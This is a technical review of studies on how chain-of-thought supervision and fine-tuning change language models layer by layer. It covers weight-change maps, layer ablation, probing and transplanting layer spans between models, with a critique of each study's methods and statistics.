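The layers divide the work much as they do in Huang and colleagues' proof about parity, but this model has no built-in gates that assign steps to layers. However, two layers allow few other arrangements, and the 12-layer GPT-2 Small could spread the same work very differently. The evidence for the stages comes mainly from attention patterns. Bai and colleagues changed digits in the question to see which ones affected the answer, but they didn't swap internal states to confirm what each layer contributes.

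The answer-only model learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit first, then the third-lowest. It never learned the four middle digits. Once it had learned the others, almost all of the gradient came from those four, yet their loss stopped falling. As with parity, a model can receive a gradient without learning the computation the task needs.

The team then trained the two-layer model without any written steps, but added a second loss:

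loss = answer loss + λ · squared error in predicting the running sums

Here λ is the weight of the added loss, which the team applied to two attention heads in layer 2. The model reached 99% accuracy. The added target replaced the trace, and the researchers chose the layer where it applied. *SIM-CoT* (2025) similarly gives each internal step its own target in models that reason in internal vectors instead of words.

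### Irrelevant traces with correct answers

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that already writes long reasoning traces, on questions paired with traces from other tasks, using 5,000 examples per task. For example, a question about making a string of 0s and 1s alternate came with reasoning about calendar dates, followed by the correct answer to the original question. The tasks were hard without written steps. Another model, Qwen3-4B, scored 15% to 18% without a trace and at least 92% with one.

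To measure how much an answer depended on the content of the trace, the team replaced the trace with an irrelevant one of equal length:

score = (log p_original − log p_replaced) / −(log p_original + log p_replaced)

Each p is the probability of the model's original answer. A score near zero means the replacement made little difference. As training on irrelevant traces continued, the scores fell relative to those of a model trained on normal traces. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to reason internally.

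This test alone can't establish that. The model's own trace was already irrelevant, so replacing it with another irrelevant trace should make little difference whether the model reasons internally or guesses. The prompts also told this model to write about the unrelated task, so unlike the comparison model, it had practised under the test conditions. The more important result is whether accuracy stays high, which the team reports was difficult to achieve.

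The score is also hard to interpret when the model is confident, because a fall in probability from 99.9% to 99% gives the same score (0.82) as a fall from 90% to 35%.

### Fine-tuning can weaken the link between trace and answer

A trace is faithful here if the final answer depends on it. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report that fine-tuning reduced faithfulness on average across four datasets. They cut traces short, replaced later steps with filler or paraphrased them, and checked whether the answer changed.

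The average decline came mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on medical exam questions (MedQA) or commonsense questions (CosmosQA). Fine-tuning had little effect on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The MedQA and CosmosQA training sets contained only answers. Llama models trained on GSM8K, the only set with written steps, tended to stay more faithful than those trained on the other two. The study is therefore better evidence about answer-only training than about CoT supervision.

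In one example, the fine-tuned Llama model responds to a medical question by repeating almost the same sentence about blurry vision at every step. Cutting this reasoning short removes nothing useful, so the answer would be unlikely to change. Faithfulness may have fallen partly because the model became less able to write useful reasoning.

In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning instead made reasoning traces more faithful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but accuracy fell by about 20%.

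### Is the answer settled before the trace?

If models usually computed the answer before writing any steps, that would explain why the position of the steps hardly matters. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained linear probes to read the values of A and B at every layer and position in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

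Before the trace, the best probe for A was right 18% to 26% of the time, depending on the model. During the trace, accuracy rose to at least 93%. For B, which takes one calculation instead of two, the best probe was right 29% to 67% of the time before the trace. The models had therefore made some progress on B while reading the problem but hadn't worked out A.

The team also copied internal states from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying states from the trace often changed the second problem's final answer to the first problem's, while copying states from the question had little effect. Each step depended mostly on the steps just before it.

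Kudo and colleagues gave existing models three worked examples in the prompt and didn't compare kinds of training, so their results show how these models use a reasoning trace, not how they learned to. They point out that models may settle on an answer early when they can recall it from general knowledge. This could explain much of the contrast with the results of Wadhwa and colleagues, who used commonsense questions that a model can often answer in a single pass.

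### Long problems still need the steps

The distillation results may not carry over to long problems. The students already answered 58% to 70% of the questions correctly with answer-only training, and their rationales were only a few dozen tokens long. With answer-only training, GPT-2 Small got none of the nine-digit multiplications right. It learned to do without the steps only when they were removed slowly, and training failed when they were removed twice as fast, so moving the steps after the answer would probably not be enough. With 11-digit numbers, even the slow schedule couldn't remove all the steps.

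Errors also matter more when an answer needs many steps. If an answer needs 50 correct steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds only about 60% of the time. Wrong steps in the training text may also do serious harm, as they did in Yao and colleagues' two-hop transformers, but they probably do less harm in a model that already has the relevant skills.

### Steps as extra targets

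The shuffled rationales weigh against the idea that CoT supervision mainly trains layers that reason. Words in random order give those layers no sequence of logical operations to learn. They can still teach a model which facts and concepts connect a question to its answer, and that knowledge could be useful in any layer that processes the question. In this case the rationale acts as an extra training target that improves the model's general representations.

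Multiplication is different because the model learns an actual procedure from the steps. The two-layer model still uses both layers, collecting pairs of digits in one and combining them in the other. If a deeper model divides the work similarly, removing the written steps should spread the procedure over more layers, as it did in Huang and colleagues' parity model. None of these teams compared weight changes layer by layer, so training could still have changed some layers much more than others.

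## Supervised fine-tuning: which weights change and which layers suffice

Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the weights most in the layers nearest the output, but training only those layers works poorly. These findings are compatible because how much a layer changes when the whole model is trained doesn't measure how much the model can learn through that layer alone. Neither finding isolates the effect of written reasoning steps, since the studies didn't compare matched models trained on worked solutions and on answers alone.

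### Weight changes in OLMo 2

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on example prompts and responses. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies it in Mistral-7B and OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The paper uses these families because each has a published base model and a published version that has had SFT but no later training on human preferences.

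To measure weight changes, they fine-tuned the models themselves and compared the four attention matrices in each layer before and after:

change = √(‖ΔQ‖² + ‖ΔK‖² + ‖ΔV‖² + ‖ΔO‖²)

Here ‖ΔQ‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the entries of Q, and the other terms are defined the same way for K, V and O. In the 40-layer 13B model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. Zhao and colleagues call this a J-shape. They don't name the training set for this measurement or say whether it contained worked solutions, and they didn't train a comparison model on answers alone.

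The J-shape is a fairly mild form of concentration. If the change were exactly 0.05 in each of the first 20 layers and then rose in a straight line to 0.10, the effective number of layers would be about 37 out of 40. The last eight layers, a fifth of the stack, would have about 29% of the total change. The measure of change also leaves out the MLPs and ignores the original size of the weights. If the top layers started with larger weights, their relative change could be no greater than in the other layers.

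Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes down through the layers. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because the residual stream gives every layer a direct path from the loss and Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size. The top layers' gradients may instead have kept a more consistent direction from step to step.

### States that diverge near the output

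The team also compared the internal states of the published base and SFT models on the same texts. One measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it takes a table K of how similar the states are for every pair of texts, centres the table, and compares the two:

CKA = Σ K_base · K_SFT / √(Σ K_base² · Σ K_SFT²)

The sums run over all pairs of texts. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the texts in the same way, even if one model's states are rotated or rescaled relative to the other's. In the 32B model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 of 64 and then fell to 0.94. The distance between the two models' average states was below 1 for most layers but rose to more than 12 in the last five.

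A change in layer 10 can alter the states in all the layers above it, even if their own weights stay the same, so some divergence near the output would occur wherever the weights had changed. The divergence measured there therefore doesn't confirm that the top layers learned the most. The distance measure also grows if the states get larger, as they seem to in the last fifth of these models. CKA doesn't depend on the size of the states, but a value of 0.94 still means that the two models arrange the texts in much the same way.

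Across the layers of the 13B model, weight change and the similarity of the states had a correlation of −0.79. Two quantities that both change steadily with depth will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other.

Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing blocks of layers in the base model with the corresponding SFT layers, and vice versa. In the 13B base model, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.001. Replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to show much, because a score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.004 even on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. The team reports a similar pattern on other datasets and models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the swaps mainly show that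 the two models are nearly interchangeable on such tests.

### Better results from training the middle

Zhao and colleagues then divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal segments and trained LoRA additions in some segments but not others. They call the version that trains only middle segments Mid-Block Efficient Tuning. The baseline was LoRA in every layer. These are the reported percentages of right answers on GSM8K:

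| Model | All layers | Best middle setting | Segments trained, counting from the input | One segment at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 19 | not stated | – | 13.5 (top) |
| 7B | 28 | 37.5 | second | not stated |
| 13B | 27 | 30 | second to fourth | 22 (bottom) |
| 32B | 29 | 32 | second and third | 25 (bottom) |

The 7B model has the largest gain, 9.5 points above the baseline. Zhao and colleagues call the segment that produced this gain "upper-middle", but by their notation it is the second fifth from the input, roughly layers 6 to 12 of 32, which is in the lower half of the model.

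The team gives no random seeds for these results, so it isn't clear how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. If the scores come from all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the 9.5-point gap is about five standard errors, while the three-point gaps in the larger models are less than two. The best setting also differs from model to model, and picking the best of several noisy results makes the advantage look larger than it is. Oddly, the 13B and 32B models score lower than the 7B model at its best, which suggests that something other than the choice of layers limited them.

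The parameter counts may not be equal either. Zhao and colleagues say that they kept the number of trainable weights "nearly constant", but also that the best 32B setting used fewer than the baseline. The LoRA ranks they list are 8 and 64. If they used only these ranks, the counts can't match, because one fifth of the layers at rank 64 has 1.6 times as many LoRA weights as all the layers at rank 8, and only a fifth as many when the ranks are equal.

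GSM8K's training problems come with worked solutions, so training on them as published is chain-of-thought supervision. However, the study doesn't describe the format of its targets. Its scores don't show whether the targets included the worked solutions, because Deng and colleagues got 38% from Mistral 7B by training on answers alone, about the same as the best OLMo 2 result.

The advantage of the middle layers doesn't seem to be specific to reasoning. The team repeated the test on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, with the 13B model divided into ten segments. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the lowest segment to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the highest. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern when training a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests. Training layers 17 to 32 of 48 gave a better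 balance of safety and reasoning than training 16 earlier or 16 later layers. That study didn't include a comparison model trained only on answers either.

### The largest changes need not be the most useful

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, found the same split on a much larger scale. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters each, using ten datasets of general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. Weights changed more in higher layers, but the change correlated most strongly with the gain in accuracy about 60% of the way up the stack.

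The correlation is calculated across models at one layer, so that layer's average change does not affect it. Suppose three models gain 2, 4 and 6 points. If their top layers change by 10, 11 and 10 units and a middle layer changes by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation with the gain is zero for the top layers and perfect for the middle layer. This could happen if all fine-tuning adapted the top layers to the wording and format of the new responses, but only useful training changed the middle layers much.

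Still, this doesn't show that changing the middle layers causes the gains. The datasets differ in their questions, the length of their texts and how predictable those texts are to the base model. Some contain worked mathematical solutions and others mostly short answers, but the study never trains on the same questions with and without worked solutions. Its peak, at 60% of the depth, is also much deeper than the segment that worked best in the 7B OLMo 2 model, at 20% to 40%.

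Zhao and colleagues report that training only the middle layers does better than training all of them. The reason is still unclear, since training every layer could have made the same changes. One possible explanation is that changing the top layers does damage. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on a set of instructions. It was 14.53 in the 13B base model, 14.54 after training middle segments and 14.70 after training every layer. The difference is consistent with damage but very small. Differences in rank or an unsuitable learning rate could equally explain why training every layer did worse.

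### Four blocks of Llama 3

Gurses, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DiaBlo*, ran a cleaner comparison of where training works. Their method divides each weight matrix into a grid of blocks and trains only the blocks on the diagonal. With a 64-by-64 grid, this is one weight in 64. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, on GSM8K and allowed only eight neighbouring layers to learn at a time:

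| Layers trained | Layers above them | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 24 | 60.67 |
| 8–15 | 16 | 58.92 |
| 16–23 | 8 | 40.47 |
| 24–31 | 0 | 31.63 |

In a separate experiment, training the diagonal blocks in every layer gave 67.68%, so the first eight layers alone came within seven points of that result. Every layer of this model has matrices of the same shapes, so any eight layers have the same number of trainable weights if the grid is the same. Zhao and colleagues' experiment did not control for the number of trainable weights in this way.

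The target texts almost certainly contained worked solutions, because 67.68% is far above what Deng and colleagues' similarly sized Mistral 7B reached with answers alone. But Gurses and colleagues didn't also train on answers alone, so we can't tell whether the early layers would have been just as useful for that. They also don't report repeated runs, and the gap between the first two blocks is small enough to be chance. The large drop is between layers 8–15 and layers 16–23.

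They also trained only some kinds of matrices at a time. Training just Q and K, the matrices that determine where attention goes, worked substantially worse than training either of two groups that included MLP matrices. Maps of weight change that cover only the attention matrices, like the one for OLMo 2, may therefore miss the changes that matter most for arithmetic.

### Why lower layers have an advantage

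Suppose training adds a small vector δ to the output of layer l. By the time it reaches the top of the stack, it has become approximately

(I + J_(N−1)) · … · (I + J_(l+1)) · δ

Each factor represents a layer above l that can respond to the change. A change in layer 5 can make layer 12 attend to a different number, which can make layer 20 calculate something different. A change in the last layer has no such factors, so it can only alter how the model turns an existing state into a prediction.

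With written steps, a change near the top can also influence later calculations by changing which token the model writes, because that token then passes through every layer. This might partly explain why training layers 24–31 still gave 31.63%. Without the untrained model's score under the same conditions, it isn't clear how much of that figure came from training.

The formula doesn't say how many layers need to come after the change. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, measured this with a simple task. The model reads a short program such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" among lines that belong to other chains and has to give the value of D. On chains of 24 lines, the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer 15.5% of the time. The team then froze the whole model and trained one small addition to the residual stream h at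 the input to layer 14:

h ← s·h + B·A·h

Here s is a single number and B·A is a rank-8 matrix, which makes 65,537 trainable numbers in all. Accuracy rose to 99%. The addition works on each token separately, so the frozen layers above it have to pass information from one line of the program to another.

Jin and colleagues found that between about layers 16 and 22, the models use earlier lines of the program to identify which chain each line belongs to. When they blocked attention in layers 14 to 22 from each line to the line that defines its variable, accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines fell to about the 50% expected from guessing. Blocking the same attention in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or more. Training had changed the weights at layer 14, but most of the new computation happened in later layers whose weights hadn't changed.

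Moving the addition from layer 20 to layer 21 reduced the length of the chains the model could follow with 80% accuracy from 20.5 lines to 5.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, the drop came between layers 13 and 15. This is close to where Gurses and colleagues' results fall in a model with the same number of layers, although chains of variables and school arithmetic are very different tasks. It also fits the small difference between their first two blocks, since both include layers before this point.

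Jin and colleagues trained only on final answers, with an added loss term that kept the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's. Lower layers can therefore have an advantage even when the training targets contain no written steps. If the same advantage appears when training on worked solutions, the solutions may not be the cause.

The layers that matter most to a finished model can differ from those that are most useful to train. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) found that disabling a single layer of a Llama model usually hurt mathematical performance most when that layer was 15 or 18. Layer 18 belongs to one of the blocks that gave poor results when trained alone.

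Training lower layers isn't always better, however. In the 13B and 32B OLMo 2 models, training only the bottom fifth of the layers gave worse results than training every layer or the middle segments. A change in the bottom layers also disturbs all the layers above, which may not be able to use it. The studies agree that training only the top layers works poorly, but they don't agree on which layers are best to train.

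### Adding only the changes with small gradients

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, used weight changes in a different way. They wanted to give existing models reasoning ability without further training, by copying over part of what another model had learned. They subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces, and added a selection of the differences to the first model:

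new weights = base weights + mask × (reasoning weights − base weights)

The mask is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the rest. To choose them, Yang and colleagues ran the reasoning model on 100 examples from a set of mathematics problems with long solutions. For each weight, they averaged the absolute value of the gradient:

importance of weight j = average of |∂L/∂w_j|

When the team added the changes for the 10% of weights with the smallest gradients, the model scored 83.18 on GSM8K, compared with 87.23 for the reasoning model itself. With a smaller share of these weights, it scored 70.79. Adding the changes for the weights with the largest gradients made performance collapse. The team concluded that reasoning ability is mostly located in weights with small gradients.

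Another explanation fits both results. For small changes δ_j, the effect on the loss is approximately

change in loss ≈ Σ over j of (∂L/∂w_j) · δ_j

If the gradients are tiny, even fairly random changes have little effect and the base model keeps its existing ability, but if they are large, an incomplete set of changes can easily break the model. Suppose training doubles a signal in one layer and halves the weight applied to it in the next. The two changes cancel out, but copying only the first leaves the signal doubled. The collapse therefore shows that the model is sensitive to changes in these weights, but it doesn't show that the weights are unrelated to reasoning.

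The GSM8K score of the untouched base model is missing. Two related models without the reasoning training, one tuned for safety and one for medicine, scored 69.42 and 69.40. If the base model would score about the same, 70.79 is almost no recovery. The score of 83.18 is stronger evidence that ability was transferred, and the full merging method adds some more. Merging the safety model's changes with the 5% of reasoning changes that had the smallest gradients produced a model that solved 10 of 30 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The safety model solved 4 and the reasoning model 18. Yang and colleagues allowed the reasoning model up to 32,768 tokens per answer and the ordinary models only 4,096, so part of the difference could come from the higher limit.

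A random mask of the same size would be a useful control. Gurses and colleagues tried something similar with a different model, Llama 3 8B. After fully fine-tuning it on GSM8K, they kept a random 1/64 of the individual weight changes, scaled them by 0.75 and discarded the rest. The model still scored 64.05%. If a random selection works this well, success with the low-gradient weights is weak evidence that the ability is located in them. DeepSeek's distilled model was trained much more extensively, though, so a random selection might do worse there.

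The choice of base model is another complication. DeepSeek lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra mathematical training, as the starting point for its 7-billion-parameter distilled model, so the differences that Yang and colleagues copied would include the effects of both the mathematical training and the reasoning traces. They report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, so this can't be the whole explanation.

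Even the small gradients are hard to interpret, because the team measured them after training, when the reasoning model already predicted such solutions well. A weight that changed a lot during training can have a gradient near zero at the end because it has reached a good value. The mask also selects individual weights from the whole network, without showing how they are distributed among layers. The experiment included no model trained on the same problems with answers alone, so it can't separate the effect of written steps from that of other training.

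### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to fine-tune matched models with and without written reasoning steps and report how much the weights change in each layer. Several teams have trained the models such a study would need. For example, *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same questions with the same settings, once with reasoning before the answer and once with the answer alone. It compared the models' accuracy and calibration, but not their weights.

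*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) shows how tightly the comparison could be controlled. It fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems and responses, with the same LoRA settings and number of updates, using three random seeds for each version. The versions differed only in whether the prompt asked for an output format in ordinary words or with an invented code.

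A comparison of CoT supervision with answer-only training can't be quite as strict, because the target texts have to differ in length as well as content. It would therefore need a third model as a control, trained on the same answers with unhelpful text as long as the worked solutions. Li and colleagues' gradient measurements lacked this control.

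## Reasoning models compared with their base models

Mathematical reasoning in a language model depends heavily on a few layers, which are already critical before the model learns to write long reasoning traces. Reasoning training changes weights in layers throughout the model. It also changes how a limited span of layers relates to the rest of the network, and copying those layers into another model usually raises its math scores by a few points. All of this evidence comes from published models, which differ from their base models in much more than whether their training text included written steps.

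### Removing one layer at a time

The simplest way to test whether a layer matters is to switch it off. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues did this in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* by setting all the attention and MLP weights in one layer to zero. The layer then adds nothing to the residual stream, which passes to the next layer unchanged.

Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B in four versions each: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and a model trained with reinforcement learning. For each version, they removed each layer in turn and measured accuracy on GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH500, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

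Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, did the most damage, reducing mathematical accuracy by 60% to 80%. The largest losses on TriviaQA were only 10% to 30%. Those TriviaQA figures presumably exclude the earliest layers, because removing layer 1 from Qwen or the first two layers from Llama stops the model from writing coherent text. The critical layers were the same in all four versions and at every difficulty level. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training establishes these layers and that later training refines the model without restructuring them.

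The experiment shows that the same layers remain critical after training, but it doesn't show where the new learning occurred. A layer can stay critical whether later training changes its weights a lot or not at all.

### What a critical layer does

Two sample answers suggest that the critical layers may matter more for calculation than for reasoning in general, though two examples are weak evidence. The problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still calculates that she reads 0.4 pages a minute and sets up 120 divided by 0.4, but it gets 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama divides 20 by 8 and gets 4, then divides 480 by 60 and gets 96. Both models follow a sensible plan but get the arithmetic wrong. TriviaQA can't show whether the layers matter more for calculation or for reasoning, because its questions require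 very little of either.

Small losses also compound over a long solution. If removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, accuracy on a 20-step problem falls from 82% to 36%. This could explain part of the contrast between mathematics and factual recall, but not why layer 23 matters more than its neighbours. Long problems without arithmetic, such as Jin and colleagues' chains of variables, would be a better comparison for mathematics than factual recall is.

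A more general objection is that removing a layer shows that the network depends on the layer's output, not that the reasoning happens there. The later layers were trained on a residual stream that includes this layer's contribution. Without it, they receive vectors unlike any in training and may fail even if they do most of the reasoning. Removal can also understate a layer's role. If two layers can do the same work, removing either one does little harm, although both take part in the reasoning.

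Nepal and colleagues also sorted each layer's token states into clusters and compared these with the clusters in the first layer, using normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. On a text of 14 solved mathematics problems, the score fell sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, but it barely fell on trivia. They guess that the critical layers mix different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. They call this analysis exploratory because it uses only one text for each task.

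### Kinds of reasoning step

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the kind of step a model is writing could be identified from its internal states. They used eight kinds of step, adapted from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, including breaking a problem into parts, recalling a formula, making a deduction and doing arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the steps in 500 to 700 correct solutions per model and dataset. Its label matched that of the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled steps.

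For each kind of step, the team computed the direction in a layer's states from the average of all other steps to the average of that kind. A new step's score is how far its state lies along this direction. They judged the scores by AUROC, the chance that a random step of the right kind scores higher than a random step of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC was highest in the middle layers.

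A step's words alone are often enough to predict what kind of step it is. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier that used only the words scored 0.849 and one that used only the step's position in the solution scored 0.718, compared with 0.937 for the internal states. This comparison favors the internal states, because attention gives them information about the preceding text. When a step's first token was prevented from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the score for that token's state fell. A word classifier that also used those 30 tokens would be a stricter baseline. But vocabulary can't fully explain the result, because identical words have different states in the middle and later layers when they belong to different kinds of step.

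The scores hardly depend on whether a step is correct. Among solutions with wrong final answers, the AUROC was 0.955 for steps with factual errors and 0.971 for steps without them. So the middle layers contain accurate information about the kind of step, but they may not carry out the step itself, such as calculating a sum.

The two methods also point to different layers. Jeong and colleagues could best tell the steps apart in the middle layers, but Qwen2.5-7B's critical layer 23 is well above the middle of its 28 layers. Llama's layers 15 and 18 are near the middle of its 32. Jeong and colleagues didn't compare models before and after reasoning training, so their results don't show whether training created or strengthened these labels.

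### A map of how the layers relate

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared six base models (three sizes of Ministral, two of Qwen and one of Llama) with their reasoning-trained versions to see which layers reasoning training changes. The method comes from neuroscience, where a "gradient" is an axis along which the connections of brain regions gradually change. This gradient is unrelated to the gradient of the loss.

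The team built a map of each model in four steps:

1. Run the model on 87 problems from MATH500 and record its internal vectors at 11 places in every layer. A 32-layer model has 352 such places.
2. Measure how similar each place is to every other place in the same model, using CKA, the measure that Zhao and colleagues used to compare two versions of OLMo 2.
3. Keep the strongest 10% of each place's similarities. Call the cosine similarity between the resulting patterns for places u and v W_uv.
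4. Treat these numbers as the odds of a random walk between places, and find the vectors ψ that the walk only rescales:

P_uv = W_uv / (sum of W_uv' over all places v')

P·ψ = λ·ψ

The ψ with the largest λ has the same value everywhere and is of no use. The next one gives each place a coordinate, and places that the walk moves between easily get similar coordinates. The team rotated the reasoning model's coordinates to match the base model's as closely as possible, averaged them within each layer to get g_l, and took the difference:

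displacement of layer l = |g_l(reasoning) − g_l(base)|

A displaced layer has changed its relationship to the rest of the network, which can happen even if its own weights have barely changed.

The maps kept much the same shape after reasoning training. In each pair, Lee and colleagues selected one run of neighbouring layers with high displacement, covering 15% to 35% of all layers. Average displacement inside these spans was 1.29 to 2.69 times the average outside them. This concentration is mild, since if eight of 32 layers had twice the displacement of the others, the effective number of layers would still be about 29. Some excess is inevitable because the team chose each span for its high displacement.

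### Weight changes in other places

The same team measured how much each layer's weights, including its MLP weights, changed relative to their original size. The changes were spread across the layers, with no peaks matching those in displacement.

The team compared the two measures using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both rank the layers in the same order, −1 if they rank them in reverse order, and about zero if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it for the change from base to instruction-tuned model and from base to reasoning model in all six families. The median of the 12 values was −0.014, which rules out a consistent link, although some individual values could still be clearly positive and others clearly negative.

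In four of the six pairs, the largest relative weight changes were near the input, in spans that began at layer 0 or 1. In OLMo 2, weights changed most near the output, but the two studies measured weight change differently.

### Copying the span into another model

Each reasoning model also had an instruction-tuned sibling with the same architecture. Lee and colleagues copied all the weights in the displaced span from the reasoning model (the donor) into this sibling (the host), without any further training. For comparison, they copied spans of the same width from elsewhere. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems. These are the percentages of right answers, averaged over the six hosts:

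| Layers copied from the reasoning model | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 23.6 | 16.0 |
| Span with high displacement | 76.8 | 27.7 | 21.1 |
| Span around the largest weight change | 70.4 | 18.9 | 14.9 |
| Span around the largest change in CKA similarities | 73.1 | 21.3 | 16.5 |
| Middle of the stack | 70.6 | 20.9 | 17.2 |

In every host and on every test, copying the displaced span did better than copying the layers whose weights had changed most. Compared with the untouched host, the smallest Ministral model rose from 13.1% to 25.0% on AIME 2025, but Llama fell from 5.0% to 3.1% on AIME 2024. On 413 other problems from MATH500, accuracy rose in five of the six hosts, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and fell by one point in the sixth.

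Longer answers don't seem to explain the gains. The team made five of the unmodified hosts write more by adding the word "Wait" whenever they stopped too soon. On AIME, four of the five did better with the copied span than with the added "Wait". On MATH-87, two hosts did slightly better with the added "Wait".

The displaced span's advantage over other spans comes partly from fitting the host better. Copied layers weren't trained with the host layers around them, and a poor fit can destroy abilities the host already had. After receiving the displaced span, hosts still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% after receiving spans that didn't overlap it. Those other spans could carry just as much reasoning ability but fit the host less well, so the gains over the unmodified hosts are better evidence of transfer than the comparison between spans.

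### How much of the improvement the span carries

Copying a span into the host recovers only a small part of the improvement from reasoning training. On the 413 other problems, the smaller Qwen host scored 83.5%, the host with the copied span 85.5%, and the donor 93.0%. The same three scores were 80.4%, 82.6% and 93.7% for the larger Qwen model, and 50.1%, 53.8% and 86.0% for Llama. In these three families, copying the span closed between a tenth and a fifth of the gap between host and donor. The span may contribute more in the donor, where the surrounding layers trained with it, but most of the improvement seems to need changes outside the span. Two of the Ministral donors scored lower than their hosts, so there was no gap to close.

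Researchers can study chain-of-thought supervision more directly in OLMo 3 7B, because its developers published intermediate versions from its fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Lee and colleagues found that the displacement of layers 8 to 14 was close to its final pattern after 12,000 training steps. But accuracy on the two AIME sets rose by another 18 and 13 points after that.

The team then copied seven consecutive layers at a time from the fully fine-tuned model into the base model, trying 13 positions. The base model solved an average of 34.7 of the 87 problems. Copying layers 8 to 14 raised this to 41.7, but copying layers 22 to 28 raised it to 44.7. Ten of the 13 positions gave some improvement, so fine-tuning had made useful changes across much of the model. The ranking of the best positions could be due to chance, since the base model solved from 30 to 39 problems in different runs.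 Part of the gain may also come from finishing answers properly, because the scoring counted endless or repetitive responses as wrong.

Layers can carry an ability without being necessary for it. In a Llama model specialised in medicine, the same method selected layers 13 to 18. Copying them into the model's instruction-tuned parent raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Yet replacing those layers of the medical model with the parent's did not lower its accuracy, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%. A layer-removal experiment might therefore have missed these layers, even though they evidently carried medical competence.

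The critical layers also don't always fall within the displaced spans, so a model's most vulnerable layers appear to be a poor guide to where training has reorganised it. Both studies examined the same two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models. In the Llama model, the displaced span runs from layer 15 to layer 22 and includes both critical layers. In the Qwen model, it runs from layer 12 to layer 18, ending five layers below critical layer 23.

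### What else differs between the models

None of the six families includes a model trained on the same questions as the reasoning model but with answers alone. The Qwen and Llama reasoning models learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, while the Ministral ones went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on preferences. Each differs from its base model in the training questions, the length and style of the responses and the amount of training. The instruction-tuned hosts could also write out their reasoning, and were prompted to do so in the tests. The experiment therefore compares different kinds of further training more than training with and without written steps.

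The location of the selected spans depends heavily on the reference model and the input text. When Lee and colleagues measured displacement from the instruction-tuned sibling instead of the base model, the selected spans in all three Ministral families moved to completely different layers, between 0 and 13. They acknowledge that neither reference isolates the effect of reasoning training. Spans selected with AIME 2025 problems never overlapped those selected with MATH-87, and copying the AIME spans beat copying random spans in only one of six families.

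### Changes in features instead of layers

Learning could be concentrated in a few internal features even if it is spread over many layers. A feature is a direction in a model's internal states that represents something, such as doubt about an earlier step. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, used a crosscoder to compare models before and after fine-tuning on chain-of-thought data. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models, so researchers can see which features the two models share.

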